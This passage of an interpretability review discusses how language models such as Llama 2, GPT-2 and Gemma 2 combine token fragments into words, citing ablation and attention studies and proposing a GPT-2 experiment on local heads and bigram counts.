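Kaplan and colleagues compared real and invented words on a larger scale. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 splits into two to four tokens and made invented words by shuffling the tokens, while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier then labeled each sequence as real or invented based on the four most similar examples in the training set.

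The classifier's accuracy using the stream at the last token was close to chance in the first few layers, improved between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%. The model apparently detects the complete word rather than just a plausible beginning.

The low accuracy in the first layers is weak evidence that attention heads deliver previous-token information in the same way for every pair, and that the MLPs then gradually separate real words from invented ones. The embedding of the last token probably still dominates the stream in those layers, so the most similar examples would tend to share that token. This would make the two groups hard to tell apart, because the shuffling gives real and invented words roughly the same final tokens. A few neurons could also already separate the groups without changing the overall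 distances enough to affect this classifier.

To test the MLPs' causal role, the researchers split words by hand, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They found the layers where the MLP's output could be decoded as the whole word, about 5% of all layers, and set those outputs to zero. The share of words they could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had little effect.

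This test is slightly circular, because they removed the outputs that resembled the word and then checked whether the stream still resembled it. A second test avoids this problem by asking the model to name the capital of a country whose name they had split. Removing the matching MLP outputs lowered its accuracy from 88% to 41%, while removing random ones lowered it to 74%. The MLPs clearly contribute to recognising the word, but attention may also contribute in a way that depends on the pair.

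### Evidence that attention depends on the pair

Kaplan and colleagues also measured attention, but they compared two-token words with single-token words. For 5,571 two-token words in Wikipedia text, they averaged how much attention the second token gives to the first in each layer of Llama 2 7B. As a control, they measured how much single-token words attend to the token before them. Attention was higher within two-token words in layers 1 and 2, and lower in layer 0 and in layers 3 to 17.

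This result concerns attention weight, the first meaning of contribution, and seems to support pair-dependent delivery. However, the two groups also have different kinds of current token. A fragment such as "ing" may attend strongly to any preceding token because fragments usually continue a word. The published comparison covers only real words. Measuring attention in the shuffled nonwords would show whether the heads distinguish a real beginning from a wrong one.

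*Inside the LLM Word Factory* reports a similar contrast in effects. Replacing layer 1's attention output closed only 6.2% of the gap for ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Attention therefore has about eight times as large an effect when the tokens form one word.

The measurement comes from layer 30, though, after many MLPs have processed the result. The head might deliver "the" just as strongly as the first piece of a word, and later layers might use "the" less. Removal effects on a neuron's output have the same problem.

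Much later in the model, attention clearly depends on familiarity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied basketball players, films, cities and songs in Google's Gemma 2 models. They counted an entity as known if the model recalled at least two facts about it and as unknown if all its answers were wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features that are active at the last token of known entities and others that are active for unknown ones. For example, "12 Angry Men" activates the known-entity features, while the altered title "20 Angry Men" activates the unknown-entity features.

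In Gemma 2 2B, heads 18.5 and 20.3 attend from the end of the prompt to the last token of an entity's name, and more strongly when the entity is known. Ferrando and colleagues tested the cause by adding the direction of the "unknown" feature to the residual stream at that token, which reduced attention to the name even for known entities. Adding the "known" feature increased it.

In Ferrando and colleagues' comparison of known and unknown entities, recognition comes first and controls attention in the later heads that retrieve facts. In the circuit proposed for neuron 0.2946, attention to the preceding token helps produce the recognition, so the two findings concern different steps. Ferrando and colleagues also confirmed that early heads bring the parts of a name together at its last token, but their comparison of attention concerns the later heads.

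Ferrando and colleagues also base their categories on recall, not corpus counts, so a frequent name counts as unknown if the model gets all the tested facts about it wrong. Their closest test of never-seen material used 283 songs released after August 2024, past the models' training cutoff. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often. They acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training text. A new song can also be named after an old phrase.

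The direct evidence that early heads' attention depends on the token pair comes mainly from head 0.7 in GPT-2 small. This need not conflict with the results from Llama 2. Rotary embeddings make it easy for an early head in Llama 2 to select the preceding position, whereas no head in GPT-2's first layer does so sharply. GPT-2 may therefore rely partly on matching tokens where Llama 2 relies on position. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* proposes a related explanation for why models with learned position vectors assemble words more slowly, but does not test it.

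### A proposed test with local heads and bigram counts

None of these studies removes the local heads and sorts the effect on early neurons by bigram count. GPT-2 small would be a convenient model for such a test, because the likely heads are already known and the first MLP receives their output directly. The test could run as follows:

1. Choose pairs of frequent bigrams, such as "San Diego" and "Hong Kong", whose recombinations have a zero count in OpenWebText. Do the same with rare bigrams. Divide the never-seen pairs into those that fit a familiar category, such as first name and surname, and those that don't.
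2. Place all four combinations after the same neutral texts and at the same positions, at least 100 tokens from the start.
3. Record how much attention heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 give to the preceding token, and how much each head adds to the pre-activation of every neuron in the first MLP.
4. Replace the output of these heads with its average over many texts, and record the change in each neuron's pre-activation and output.
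5. Restore the heads but force them to use the same attention weights for all four combinations, with the divisor of layer normalisation held fixed.

We can use invented numbers to illustrate how the two hypotheses would differ. Suppose "San" would add 2.0 to a neuron if it received all of the head's attention, and the head's other contributions are negligible.

| Measurement | Fixed delivery | Pair-dependent delivery |
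|---|---|---|
| Attention to "San" at "Diego" and at "Kong" | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.9 and 0.3 |
| Amount added to the pre-activation | 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.8 and 0.6 |
| Interaction contrast of the pre-activation | 0 | not 0 |
| The same contrast with forced attention weights | 0 | 0 |

The pre-activation is essential because the neuron's output can show an interaction under either hypothesis. The fourth step would measure how much that output depends on the heads, and the third and fifth would show why.

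Even a nonzero contrast in the pre-activation doesn't prove that a head recognises particular pairs. Suppose the head always gives the preceding token 0.9 of its attention at "Diego" and 0.3 at "Kong", whatever that token is. If "San" adds 2.0 to the pre-activation per unit of attention and "Hong" adds 1.0, the contrast is $1.8 - 0.9 - 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6$, although the attention depends only on the current token. Using the logarithm of the ratio of attention on the preceding token to attention on the current one removes this effect, and the contrast in this example would be zero.

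With 3,072 neurons, some will respond differently to familiar pairs by chance, so the researchers should select neurons with half of the pairs and test them with the other half. Removing heads 0.0 and 0.6 in a separate run would be a useful control, because both have fairly high affinities for real predecessors but spread their attention over about fifty tokens. The researchers could apply the same procedure to head 4.11 and the MLP of layer 4. Head 4.11 attends to the preceding token on nearly any text, so its attention should hardly vary with the pair's count.

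Pythia would allow a stricter version of this comparison, with heads in layer 0 and neurons in layer 1. The order of its training texts is known, so researchers can calculate exactly how often a pair had occurred by each saved checkpoint. They could follow a pair from before its first occurrence until it becomes frequent, alongside a matched pair that never occurs. If attention to the first token rose only for the pair that became frequent, the head would be learning the pair itself. If attention rose equally for both while the neurons learned to separate them, the pair-specific learning would be happening in the MLP rather than the head.
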